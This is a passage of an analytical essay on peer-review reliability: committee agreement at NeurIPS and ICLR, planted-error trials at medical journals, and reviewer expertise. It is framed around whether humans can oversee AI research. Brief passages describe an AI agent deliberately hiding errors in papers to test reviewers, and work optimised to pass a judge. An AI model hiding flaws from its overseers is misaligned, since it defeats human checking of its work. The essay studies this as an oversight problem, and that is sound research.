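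- Does the answer survive optimisation pressure, meaning selection or training that rewards work for winning a judge's approval? This favours the flaws that the judge misses, so success with ordinary papers may not carry over. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to catch them with AI assistance.

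## Whether reviewers agree on which papers are good

NeurIPS, the conference Leike's 77% figure comes from, has twice run an experiment in which two groups of reviewers separately judged the same papers. Comparing their decisions shows how much the outcome depends on the paper and how much on who reviews it.

### The NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as chairs of the 2014 conference. They divided the reviewers at random into two groups and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Each group had its own area chairs, and authors replied separately to each set of reviews. The two groups reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%.

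The chairs had expected roughly this result. Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%. But some researchers were surprised when it was put another way, that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment from 2021. Two committees judged the same 882 papers and disagreed on 203. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common.

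| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Flip rate | 49–50% | 49–52% |

The flip rate is the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other committee rejected. If the 2021 committees had picked the same numbers of papers at random, they would have had about 46 in common instead of 99, and the flip rate would have been about 77%. Reviewers were therefore responding to something in the papers. The 2014 flip rate could plausibly have been anywhere from just under 40% to just over 60%, because each committee accepted so few papers.

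The apparent improvement in 2021 comes from how the researchers counted withdrawn papers. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23% figure counts these as agreements. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014. On the other hand, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that some authors put much more effort into defending whichever copy of their paper seemed more likely to succeed, which could have made the committees disagree more.

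### How much of the agreement is chance

Two committees that reject most papers will often agree even if they choose at random. Kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In 2021, one committee accepted 23.4% of papers and the other accepted 22.1%. If each had picked papers at random at those rates, they would have accepted the same 5.2% of papers (0.234 × 0.221) and rejected the same 59.7% (0.766 × 0.779), agreeing on 64.9% in total. They actually agreed on 77.0%.

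κ = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34

The committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. The same calculation gives 0.33 for 2014, and 0.31 for 2021 excluding withdrawn papers.

Corrected for chance, agreement was higher among OpenAI's labellers than between the NeurIPS committees. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls the committees' agreement much higher, but their 77% is within the labellers' range of 70 to 80%, and the labellers were less likely to agree by chance. If they were choosing between two equally likely options, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, so their kappa would be between 0.4 and 0.6. With more options, chance agreement would be lower and their kappa higher.

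*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that kappa makes peer review look less reliable than it is, and recommends alternatives, including one by the statistician Kilem Gwet. Gwet's measure assumes less chance agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. It gives the 2021 committees about 0.65, which would put them ahead of the labellers. But it would also give 0.46 to two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random, so it is a poor guide to whether the committees' decisions contain any signal.

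The committees' scores offer another way to compare them with the labellers. The average scores that the two 2021 committees gave each paper had a correlation of 0.586, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If two labellers' opinions correlated that strongly and followed a normal distribution, they would agree on about 70% of choices between two equally popular options. That is at the bottom of the range of labellers' agreement rates, even though each committee combined several reviewers' opinions and a labeller works alone.

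Leike's other figure, 94% agreement on which papers deserve a talk (an oral or a spotlight), has a bigger problem, because it mostly counts papers that neither committee chose. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, but they chose only three of the same papers. They disagreed about 48 of the 882 papers, or 5.4%. The researchers reported 5.8%, which is probably the source of Leike's figure.

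Nearly all of the remaining agreement concerned the 831 papers that neither committee chose. Two committees picking 29 and 25 papers at random would also agree about 94% of the time, with about one paper in common. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.08. NeurIPS also reports that each committee rejected more than half of the other's spotlights outright. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

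These corrections weaken Leike's evidence, but a few hours of reviewing still produced decisions well above chance.

### Journals and research funders

Journal reviewers also agree only weakly. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. If two reviewers each recommended half of all manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 would mean they agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

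Other studies in the analysis used numerical ratings, for which researchers often report an intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than between reviewers of the same manuscript. The average was 0.34. Agreement tended to be lower in larger studies, and Bornmann and colleagues consider the studies with high agreement less credible.

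The kappas of 0.17 for individual journal reviewers and 0.34 for NeurIPS committees are not directly comparable, because a committee averages out some of its members' quirks. Assuming four reviewers per committee, Huang calculates that the correlation between the 2021 committees implies a correlation of about 0.26 between two individual reviewers, which is if anything slightly below the journal average.

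Grant reviewers judge plans for research, which might be harder than judging finished papers. In 2018, Pier, Brauer and colleagues reported low agreement among reviewers of the same applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) lists intraclass correlations of 0.17 to 0.37 for individual reviewers at funders in the United States, Austria and Norway. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application for the reliability of their average rating to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

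Hesselberg and colleagues then analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to find out why reviewers disagree. Stable differences in reviewers' harshness explained only 3.1% of the variation in how far their scores departed from an application's average score. Most of the disagreement was specific to the application or unexplained. Adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers would therefore reduce disagreement very little.

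Some funders get much higher agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts rating proposals for a European research programme, even before they met to discuss them. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several studies that found correlations of around 0.2, and treats that programme as one of two exceptions.

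Reviewers might recognise bad work more reliably than good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the best ones. The NeurIPS decisions are not evidence that bad papers are easier to recognise. In 2021, each committee rejected about 85% of the papers that the other rejected and accepted about half of those that the other accepted, but a committee choosing at random would have rejected about 78% of the first group and accepted about 22% of the second. Both results are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

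### Why agreement fell at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores. Without having every paper reviewed twice, researchers can use the scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree.

Huang did this for the conferences from 2017 to 2025. He separated the part of each score that a paper's reviewers shared from the part specific to one review, then used the results to simulate two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers. Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and found that it somewhat underestimated disagreement, predicting 21.9% with four reviewers per committee when the actual rate was 26.6%. Adding randomness to the final decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%.

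Huang found no robust trend in reviewer disagreement over the nine years. It seemed to rise when he held the number of reviewers fixed, but about two-thirds of that rise came from changes in which papers authors withdrew.

Scores from before the reviewers' discussion show a different trend. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' first impressions of a paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, whose reviewing began in 2026. The number of papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458 over the same period.

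Reviewers agreed less as the papers became harder to tell apart. Two people guessing heights by eye will agree well on who is taller in a mixed group of adults and children. They will agree less if everyone is within a few centimetres of the same height, even if their guesses are as accurate as before. If overworked reviewers had become more careless, the scores for each paper should have become more scattered, and through 2025 they did not.

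Arbuzov and colleagues measured both effects using variance, a standard measure of spread. If *B* is the variance between papers and *W* is the variance among reviews of the same paper, the correlation between two reviews is *B* / (*B* + *W*). From 2023 to 2025, *W* fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, while *B* fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49.

- 2023: 0.73 / (0.73 + 2.27) ≈ 0.24
- 2025: 0.49 / (0.49 + 2.05) ≈ 0.19

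These figures are slightly lower than the researchers' main estimates because they are not corrected for the coarse rating scale. If *W* alone had changed, the correlation would have risen to 0.26.

The papers' scores moved closer together mainly because fewer papers received high ratings. The share of ratings that meant "clear accept" fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. The scores don't show whether the new submissions were more mediocre or reviewers became reluctant to give high ratings. ICLR changed its rating scale after 2025, so it is also unclear whether fewer high ratings explain the later decline.

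Confident reviewers agreed with each other more, but not by much. In 2023, the scores of two reviewers who both rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 had a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for two less confident reviewers. By 2025, the figures had fallen to 0.20 and 0.16. The correlation for confident reviewers fell because the papers they judged had become more alike, even though their scores for the same paper were slightly less scattered than before.

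Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by first-round score. A paper that would rank in the top tenth over many reviews had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023, and one in four in 2027. Much of that increase came in the final year, when ICLR moved to a four-level rating scale and, by early November, had collected only about three reviews per paper instead of four. Returning to about four reviews per paper would take about 50 working years of reviewers' time and raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

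### Agreement without accuracy

In that simulation, a paper belongs on the accepted list if its quality is in the top 32%, and quality means whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that this can include a shared mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree because both accept the papers with the most references.

The same caution applies to AI reviewers, since two runs of one model may agree because they miss the same things. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiments with language models and treated consistency as evidence that its system was reliable.

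Discussion can also make reviewers agree more without making them more accurate. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after the authors replied and the reviewers talked. Nearly all the ratings that changed went up, and the lowest ratings were the most likely to change. When a rating was more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other reviews, it rose half the time.

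Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers changing their scores in this pattern without learning anything new about the papers. The correlation still rose to 0.26, but the share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. A rise in agreement is therefore not evidence of better decisions. The simulation does not prove that the real discussions made decisions worse, because a real reply can correct a reviewer's misunderstanding.

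Discussion barely brought separate committees closer together at NeurIPS in 2021. The correlation between two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. If discussion helped reviewers discover something true about a paper, the committees should have agreed more afterward. Arbuzov and colleagues cite similar results from grant review. In a 2017 experiment by Pier and colleagues, members of the same mock NIH panel agreed more after discussion, while different panels agreed less. Fogelholm and colleagues found in 2012 that two panels judging 65 medical proposals agreed equally well (a kappa of 0.23) whether they discussed the proposals or simply averaged their members' scores.

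Using the 2014 NeurIPS data, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's reviewers shared. If all reviewers had shared those opinions, the average scores of two three-person committees should have had a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that members of a committee had influenced each other, so the other committee didn't share some of their common opinions.

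Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 papers to see whether the decisions were correct as well as consistent. Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, which could easily be chance). Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

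That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation, just as similar papers weakened agreement at ICLR. Citations also measure influence, so a flawed paper on a popular topic may get more of them than a sound paper on an unpopular one. Among accepted papers, citations correlated more strongly with the reviewers' confidence (0.25) than with their quality scores. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing may make reviewers more confident and also attract citations. If so, reviewers may predict citations correctly for reasons that have little to do with whether the research is correct.

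### When both reviewers are right

Reviewers can disagree without either of them being wrong. Suppose a statistician and a heart specialist review a drug trial. The statistician notices that the researchers left some patients out of the analysis, and the specialist notices that the comparison group received too low a dose of the standard treatment. Their reviews have nothing in common, but both criticisms are correct.

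Suppose a paper has ten flaws and each reviewer finds a random three. Two reviewers would have about one flaw in common and together find about five. A third would bring the total to between six and seven. Three reviewers who agreed perfectly would find only three. An editor who wants a list of flaws should therefore prefer reviewers who notice different things, as long as their criticisms are correct. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly warn that very high agreement could mean that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

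When Beygelzimer and colleagues looked at why the 2021 committees had reached different decisions, they found cases in which only one committee had noticed a real flaw. How often verdicts match doesn't show how often individual criticisms overlap, so we can't work out from the verdicts alone how common such cases are.

Two opposite explanations fit the 2021 decisions equally well. In one, the committees never reject an acceptable paper, but each accepts about 15% of the unacceptable ones. In the other, they never accept an unacceptable paper, but each rejects about half of the acceptable ones. If the committees make their mistakes independently, either explanation would result in 99 papers accepted by both committees, 203 accepted by only one and 580 rejected by both.

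| | Committees miss flaws | Committees miss merit |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable papers among the 882 | 81 | 406 |
| Acceptable papers that each committee accepts | All | About half |
| Unacceptable papers that each committee rejects | About 85% | All |
| Share of accepted papers that are unacceptable | About 60% | None |

The committees probably miss some merit and some flaws, and also differ reasonably over what counts as acceptable. But the two errors have very different consequences for an overseer who relies on reviewers to check AI research. If the committees mainly miss merit, the overseer loses a lot of good work but can trust what gets through. If they mainly miss flaws, the overseer has little reason to trust their approval, because most of what gets through is bad, even though each committee catches 85% of the bad papers and every objection that leads to a rejection is correct.

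## How many planted errors reviewers find

Planting errors in a paper lets researchers count the flaws that reviewers miss, which can't be learned from whether reviewers agree. Several medical journals have run such trials with their own reviewers. In three large trials, the average reviewer found at most about a third of the serious errors.

### Three trials at medical journals

For a trial reported in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to the methods, analysis and interpretation of a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted but not yet printed. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports, which mentioned an average of two weaknesses each. Martyn wrote in a chapter of *Peer Review in Health Sciences* (2003) that a few reviewers found four or five, more found one or two, and many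 found none.

The study mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they have to sign their reports or don't know the authors' names. Neither significantly changed the number of weaknesses they found, but reviewers who didn't know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection.

One group received the paper as an ordinary review request and did not know about the study. It did not do significantly better or worse than the others, so the low scores probably weren't caused by reviewers trying less hard because they knew it was a test.

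William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fake paper for *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998). The fake paper described a trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* who assessed it missed about two-thirds of the major errors. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that its results did not support its conclusions.

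*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a later, larger *BMJ* trial with 607 reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They chose trials that compared ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that reviewers from any medical specialty could follow them. Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and received them one at a time, several months apart. Some reviewers had training after the first paper.

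Schroter, Black and colleagues report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008) that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers found a smaller share of the minor errors, with averages for the three papers ranging from 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, according to Houghton's *Keep calm and carry on* (2022).

| Trial | Serious errors planted | Average found | Recall |
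|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3 to 4 | About a third |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

The 29% from the first paper is the best guide to how ordinary *BMJ* reviewers perform, because nobody had received training yet and weaker reviewers had not dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

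Richard Smith edited the *BMJ* when it ran these trials. In *Peer review* (2006), Smith writes that no reviewer ever found all the errors.

### What the BMJ reviewers caught and missed

Reviewers in the larger trial noticed biased randomisation more often than any other error. In each paper, over 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. The invented drug trial with odd and even admission dates had the same kind of flaw, but its researchers hid it. A planted error has to be visible in the manuscript, so many reviewers missed a serious flaw that they could have found by reading.

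Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. A reader can question a randomisation method from its description alone, but needs to know something about the surrounding research to judge context.

Reviewers did better at reaching the right verdict. The researchers thought papers this poor should be rejected, and roughly two-thirds of reviewers recommended rejecting the first one. Many of them therefore reached the right verdict without noticing most of the errors. However, the researchers did not send anyone the unaltered papers for comparison, so it is unclear how much the planted errors affected the verdicts. Some reviewers might have rejected the unaltered papers too, since the *BMJ* publishes only a small proportion of its submissions.

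The number of errors also made the papers easier to reject. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each major error, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one of nine is then about 95%, compared with 29% if the paper had only one. A high rejection rate for papers with nine major errors is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would reject a paper with a single fatal flaw.

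Reviewers spent just under two hours on each paper, averaging 117 minutes with training and 109 without, according to the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. LeBlanc and colleagues found a median of four hours for a first review, about twice as long. In *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2015) surveyed 203 people who had reviewed trials and found that 61% spent more than two hours on a manuscript. The *BMJ* reviewers might have found more errors if they had spent as long as reviewers usually report spending.

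### What training changed

After reviewers had assessed the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group a one-day workshop, another a self-taught package, and a third no training. The workshop and the package both covered what editors want from reviewers and how to appraise a randomised trial. The reviewers assessed the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

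| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Share recommending rejection of the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, training helped reviewers find about one more of the nine errors. On the third, the advantage was about half an error and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how well each reviewer had done at the start. Editors rated review quality from 1 to 5, and the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group on the second paper. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 would matter to an editor. Over 80% of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

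Training had a more lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations. For the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Because all the test papers deserved rejection, this difference doesn't show whether training helped reviewers recognise bad papers or made them harsher towards every paper.

### The same errors with a different result

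Reviewers' scrutiny also depends on what a paper concludes. For *Testing for the presence of positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson, Warme and colleagues wrote two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between the treatments. According to a summary by EASE, the European Association of Science Editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one version. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, found fewer errors in it and gave its methods higher scores, even though the methods sections were identical.

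Emerson and colleagues found that reviewers reported an average of 0.85 planted errors in the version of the paper that showed no difference, about twice the average of 0.41 for the positive version.

Reviewers seem to have looked less hard for errors, or to have been more forgiving of them, when the treatment worked. Lack of skill alone doesn't explain the errors they missed in the positive version, since the errors were equally visible in both versions. This partly supports the asymmetry claim, because it suggests that reviewers can find more errors than they usually do. But it also means that an overseer should worry most about errors in results that people want to believe, such as a finding that a new AI system is safe.

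### Reviewers who stop once they can reject

A count of reported errors underestimates what reviewers notice if they stop after finding enough to reject the paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had done this. She had reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, apparently the one from the 1998 trial, without knowing it was part of an experiment. She listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers did the same.

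She also objects that the journal treated reviewing as spotting errors, when much of it is interpretation and judgement. Journals' instructions to reviewers lend this some support. In a study by Chauvin and colleagues, people who had reviewed trials ranked assessing the risk of bias as the most important of 36 reviewing tasks, but only 5% of editors clearly asked for it. Editors most often asked for a recommendation on publication, which a reviewer can give after finding one fatal flaw.

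Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers in their trial may have stopped early. But this was probably not the main reason for the low scores, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. If stopping early were the main reason, they should have reported the most, since they had not found grounds to dismiss the paper and anyone who wanted it revised had a reason to list everything that needed fixing. Baxt and colleagues found the same pattern. Reviewers who recommended accepting the migraine paper had found 17% of its major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejecting it.

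This comparison has a weakness, because finding more errors makes a reviewer more likely to recommend rejection. Some reviewers who recommended rejection could have found more errors if they had continued. But stopping early cannot explain why many reviewers in the 1998 *BMJ* trial reported no errors.

The spread of the scores also suggests that reviewers did not all stop at about the same point. The number of errors they found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9, according to Houghton. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of noticing each of the nine errors, and smaller still if they had all stopped after two or three. Reviewers therefore differed considerably in skill, effort or how long they kept looking.

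Reviewers can efficiently stop early when an editor only has to accept or reject a paper. Stopping early is a bigger problem when the author will fix the reported flaws and resubmit. If an AI system fixes the three flaws a reviewer listed, its paper may still have six others, and the next reviewer will have fewer obvious reasons to be suspicious.

### How much several reviewers would find

Most papers have more than one reviewer. If each has a 29% chance of finding any given error, three independent reviewers would all miss it about 36% of the time (0.71³). Together they would find about 64% of the errors, or between five and six of the nine, and would find all nine about 2% of the time.

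This calculation assumes all the errors are equally easy to find. If some are much harder than others, three reviewers will mostly find the same easy ones. Suppose two-thirds of reviewers notice each of three easy errors, while only one in ten notices each of six hard ones. A single reviewer still finds 29% of the errors on average. Three reviewers together find nearly all the easy errors but only 27% of the hard ones, or 50% of all nine.

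Shared blind spots also limit what extra reviewers can add. Suppose an editor sends a heart drug trial only to heart specialists, and four of the nine errors are statistical mistakes that none of them would notice. If each specialist has a 52% chance of finding each of the other five errors, each again finds 29% of the nine on average. Three specialists together would find about half of the nine, and adding more could never raise the total above five.

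| Reviewers | Equally findable errors | Three easy errors, six hard ones | Four errors that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 64% | 50% | 49% |
| 7 | 91% | 68% | 55% |

Some real errors are much easier to find than others. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure. The study contained 39 unplanted discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. For example, it gave percentages, such as 18.1%, that are impossible in a group of 200 patients.

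The average reader found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Some discrepancies were easier to find than others. The most obvious one was noticed by 18% of readers, but nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure severity scale that has no negative values. If all the discrepancies had been equally easy to find, about 12 of the 260 readers would have noticed each one, and the chance of all 260 missing a given one would have been about four in a million.

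These readers were not typical peer reviewers. Half were medical students, and the median reader spent 20 minutes. The researchers had asked everyone to look for discrepancies, but only 30% said afterwards that they had looked for them in both of the paper's first two tables. Their low average is therefore weak evidence of how many errors experts would find. Still, readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

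Having many readers also helped. Together they found two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed in their own lengthy analysis of the paper.

### Comparing the reviewers with the original authors

The three papers in the larger *BMJ* trial began as real reports without the planted errors. Their writers had avoided all nine major errors, but the average reviewer missed at least six. The writers therefore did better on these errors than the reviewers, the opposite of what the asymmetry claim would suggest.

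However, the design guaranteed the authors a perfect score, because researchers could only plant errors that the authors had not already made. Any mistakes the authors did make stayed in the paper, and reviewers got no credit for finding them. The researchers also started with published papers, so earlier reviewers and editors may have helped remove some errors. An average submission would have been a fairer test of what authors can do unaided.

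If a clinical trial takes at least the 1,000 hours that Leike estimates for a NeurIPS paper, the *BMJ* reviewers spent at most about 0.2% as much time as the authors, yet found more than a quarter of the major errors. This supports the claim that people can find flaws in much less time than it takes to produce the work, but not that they can find most of the flaws.

Authors may also have an advantage unrelated to time. Someone running a trial has to decide how to assign patients to treatments, so they have to think about it. A reviewer can read past the sentence describing the method without asking whether it would work, and so could fail to object to a method they would never use themselves, such as assigning patients by odd and even dates.

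None of these trials tested the reviewers as authors, but studies of ordinary papers at least show how often authors leave problems for reviewers to find.

### Gaps that review leaves in real papers

In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (2014), Hopewell, Collins and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports to see whether the authors had added details recommended in the CONSORT guideline. The reports came from journals that publish every version of a paper along with its reviews. Most had gone through two rounds of review, usually with two reviewers.

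Many of the gaps remained in the published reports. Of these reports, 54% did not explain how the researchers had kept staff from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. The lack of this safeguard, called allocation concealment, let doctors in the invented drug trial keep frail patients off the new drug. In addition, 65% of the reports did not describe harms adequately, and 50% did not say whether the study was blinded, that is, whether patients or staff were kept from knowing who received which treatment.

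The counts below show how many reports lacked a detail at first and how many of those included it in the final version.

| Detail | Missing from the first version | Added by the final version | Share of gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers generated the random sequence | 46 | 11 | 24% |
| How they concealed the allocation | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| Whether the study was blinded | 57 | 11 | 19% |
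| How they calculated the sample size | 41 | 9 | 22% |

If two reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of noticing a gap, together they would notice about half of the gaps. The authors filled at most a quarter. Hopewell and colleagues counted only 16 cases in which authors ignored a reviewer's request or answered it without changing the paper. More often, reviewers did not ask for a change. They commented on the trial design, including randomisation and blinding, in only 31% of the papers.

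These omissions were not hard to find for someone looking for them, since the researchers needed only 15 to 20 minutes per report to go through the whole checklist. At least for this kind of flaw, the problem seems to be reviewers' attention rather than their ability.

The figures also allow a rough comparison between reviewers and authors who had no guarantee of a perfect score. Authors included each of the four details in 37% to 56% of the first versions. When a detail was missing, review led them to add it only 15% to 24% of the time. Authors were therefore more likely to include a detail without being asked than to add it after review.

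This comparison is probably too harsh on reviewers, because all 93 papers were published. The sample leaves out any paper that a journal rejected after reviewers spotted a serious gap. A missing description is also less serious than a flawed method, since researchers may have concealed the allocation properly and forgotten to mention it. Some reviewers may have noticed the omission and decided it was not worth raising.

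Hopewell and colleagues also judged that most of the changes reviewers requested improved the reporting. In 27 papers, for example, authors toned down conclusions that went further than their results. But in 15 papers, reviewers asked for analyses that the researchers had not planned, and the final versions did not disclose this. The more analyses researchers run, the more likely one is to show an apparent effect by chance, and readers who don't know that an analysis was unplanned can't allow for that. In another three papers, the reviewers' comments led authors to claim more than their results supported.

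## Whether expertise, training and checklists make better reviewers

The average reviewer in the planted-error trials missed most of the errors, but some found several and others none. If criticising research takes the same skill as doing it, the best researchers should be the best reviewers, and novices should do badly. If it takes less skill, novices should do nearly as well as established researchers.

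But novices might do as well as senior researchers even if reviewing is not easy. Reviewing could be a separate skill that people do not pick up by doing research, or senior researchers could be more able but put in less effort.

### Which reviewers editors rate highly

In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007), Callaham and Tercier looked for traits that predict good reviewing at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal whose reviewers Baxt and colleagues tested with a fake migraine paper. The journal's editors rate every review from 1 to 5. Callaham and Tercier asked 306 reviewers about their backgrounds and compared the answers with the ratings of 2,856 of their reviews from a four-year period.

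Professors did not write better reviews than lower-ranked colleagues, and people who had led a funded research project, trained in critical appraisal or taken a degree in statistics or epidemiology did not either. Reviewers at university-run hospitals had 1.85 times the odds of writing an acceptable review as those in other teaching settings. If 90% of reviews from the other settings were acceptable, about 94% of those from university-run hospitals would be. People who had judged grant applications had a similar advantage. Members of journals' editorial boards were more likely than other reviewers to write excellent rather than satisfactory reviews.

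All these traits together were nearly useless for choosing reviewers. Given one excellent review and one satisfactory one, a statistical model using both reviewers' backgrounds would pick the excellent one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

However, all the reviewers in the study had finished their medical training, and the journal stops using reviewers who regularly do badly, so only 7% of the reviews were unsatisfactory. The results suggest that extra seniority adds little once a reviewer is competent, but they don't suggest that someone without medical training would do as well.

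Callaham and Tercier found four earlier studies of the same question, and none found that senior researchers wrote better reviews. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in the 1980s, high-ranking reviewers known as leaders in their field wrote the smallest share of good reviews and refused the most invitations. At the *BMJ*, reviewers under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but age and training explained only 2% of the variation in quality.

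One of the four studies, by Evans and colleagues in 1993, found much larger differences. A reviewer who was under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and didn't know who wrote the paper had an 87% chance of writing a good review. A reviewer with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and only three editors rated the reviews. Editors might also rate a review more generously when they know the reviewer. Even in this study, people who had published a lot were no better at reviewing.

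Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may do better because they are more motivated, spend more time on each review and have fewer competing duties, which would mean their advantage comes from effort rather than skill.

Reviewers do not seem to improve with practice either. Callaham and McCulloch (2011) followed reviewers at a specialty journal for 14 years and found that most received lower ratings over time, according to *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard*, a guide for reviewers. Possible reasons include mental decline, competing priorities and rising expectations. Stricter editors would give lower ratings even if the reviews stayed the same. Ratings would also tend to fall if the journal kept people whose first few reviews happened to be unusually good.

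Some people seem to be reliably better at reviewing than others. Callaham (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, reports that good reviewers at his journal usually stayed good for many years, although a modest proportion got worse. An editor can therefore learn more from someone's past reviews than from their CV.

### Novices at a machine learning conference

Graduate students are a better test of whether novices can review, because many have published little and have never reviewed a paper. For *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited students and recent graduates, nearly all from five large US universities, to review for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

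As an entrance test, 134 candidates each reviewed one of 19 manuscripts. The researchers and most of the manuscripts' authors then judged the reviews. The 52 candidates whose reviews impressed everyone who read them joined the conference's reviewers. Only 12% of them had enough publications and reviewing experience to volunteer in the normal way.

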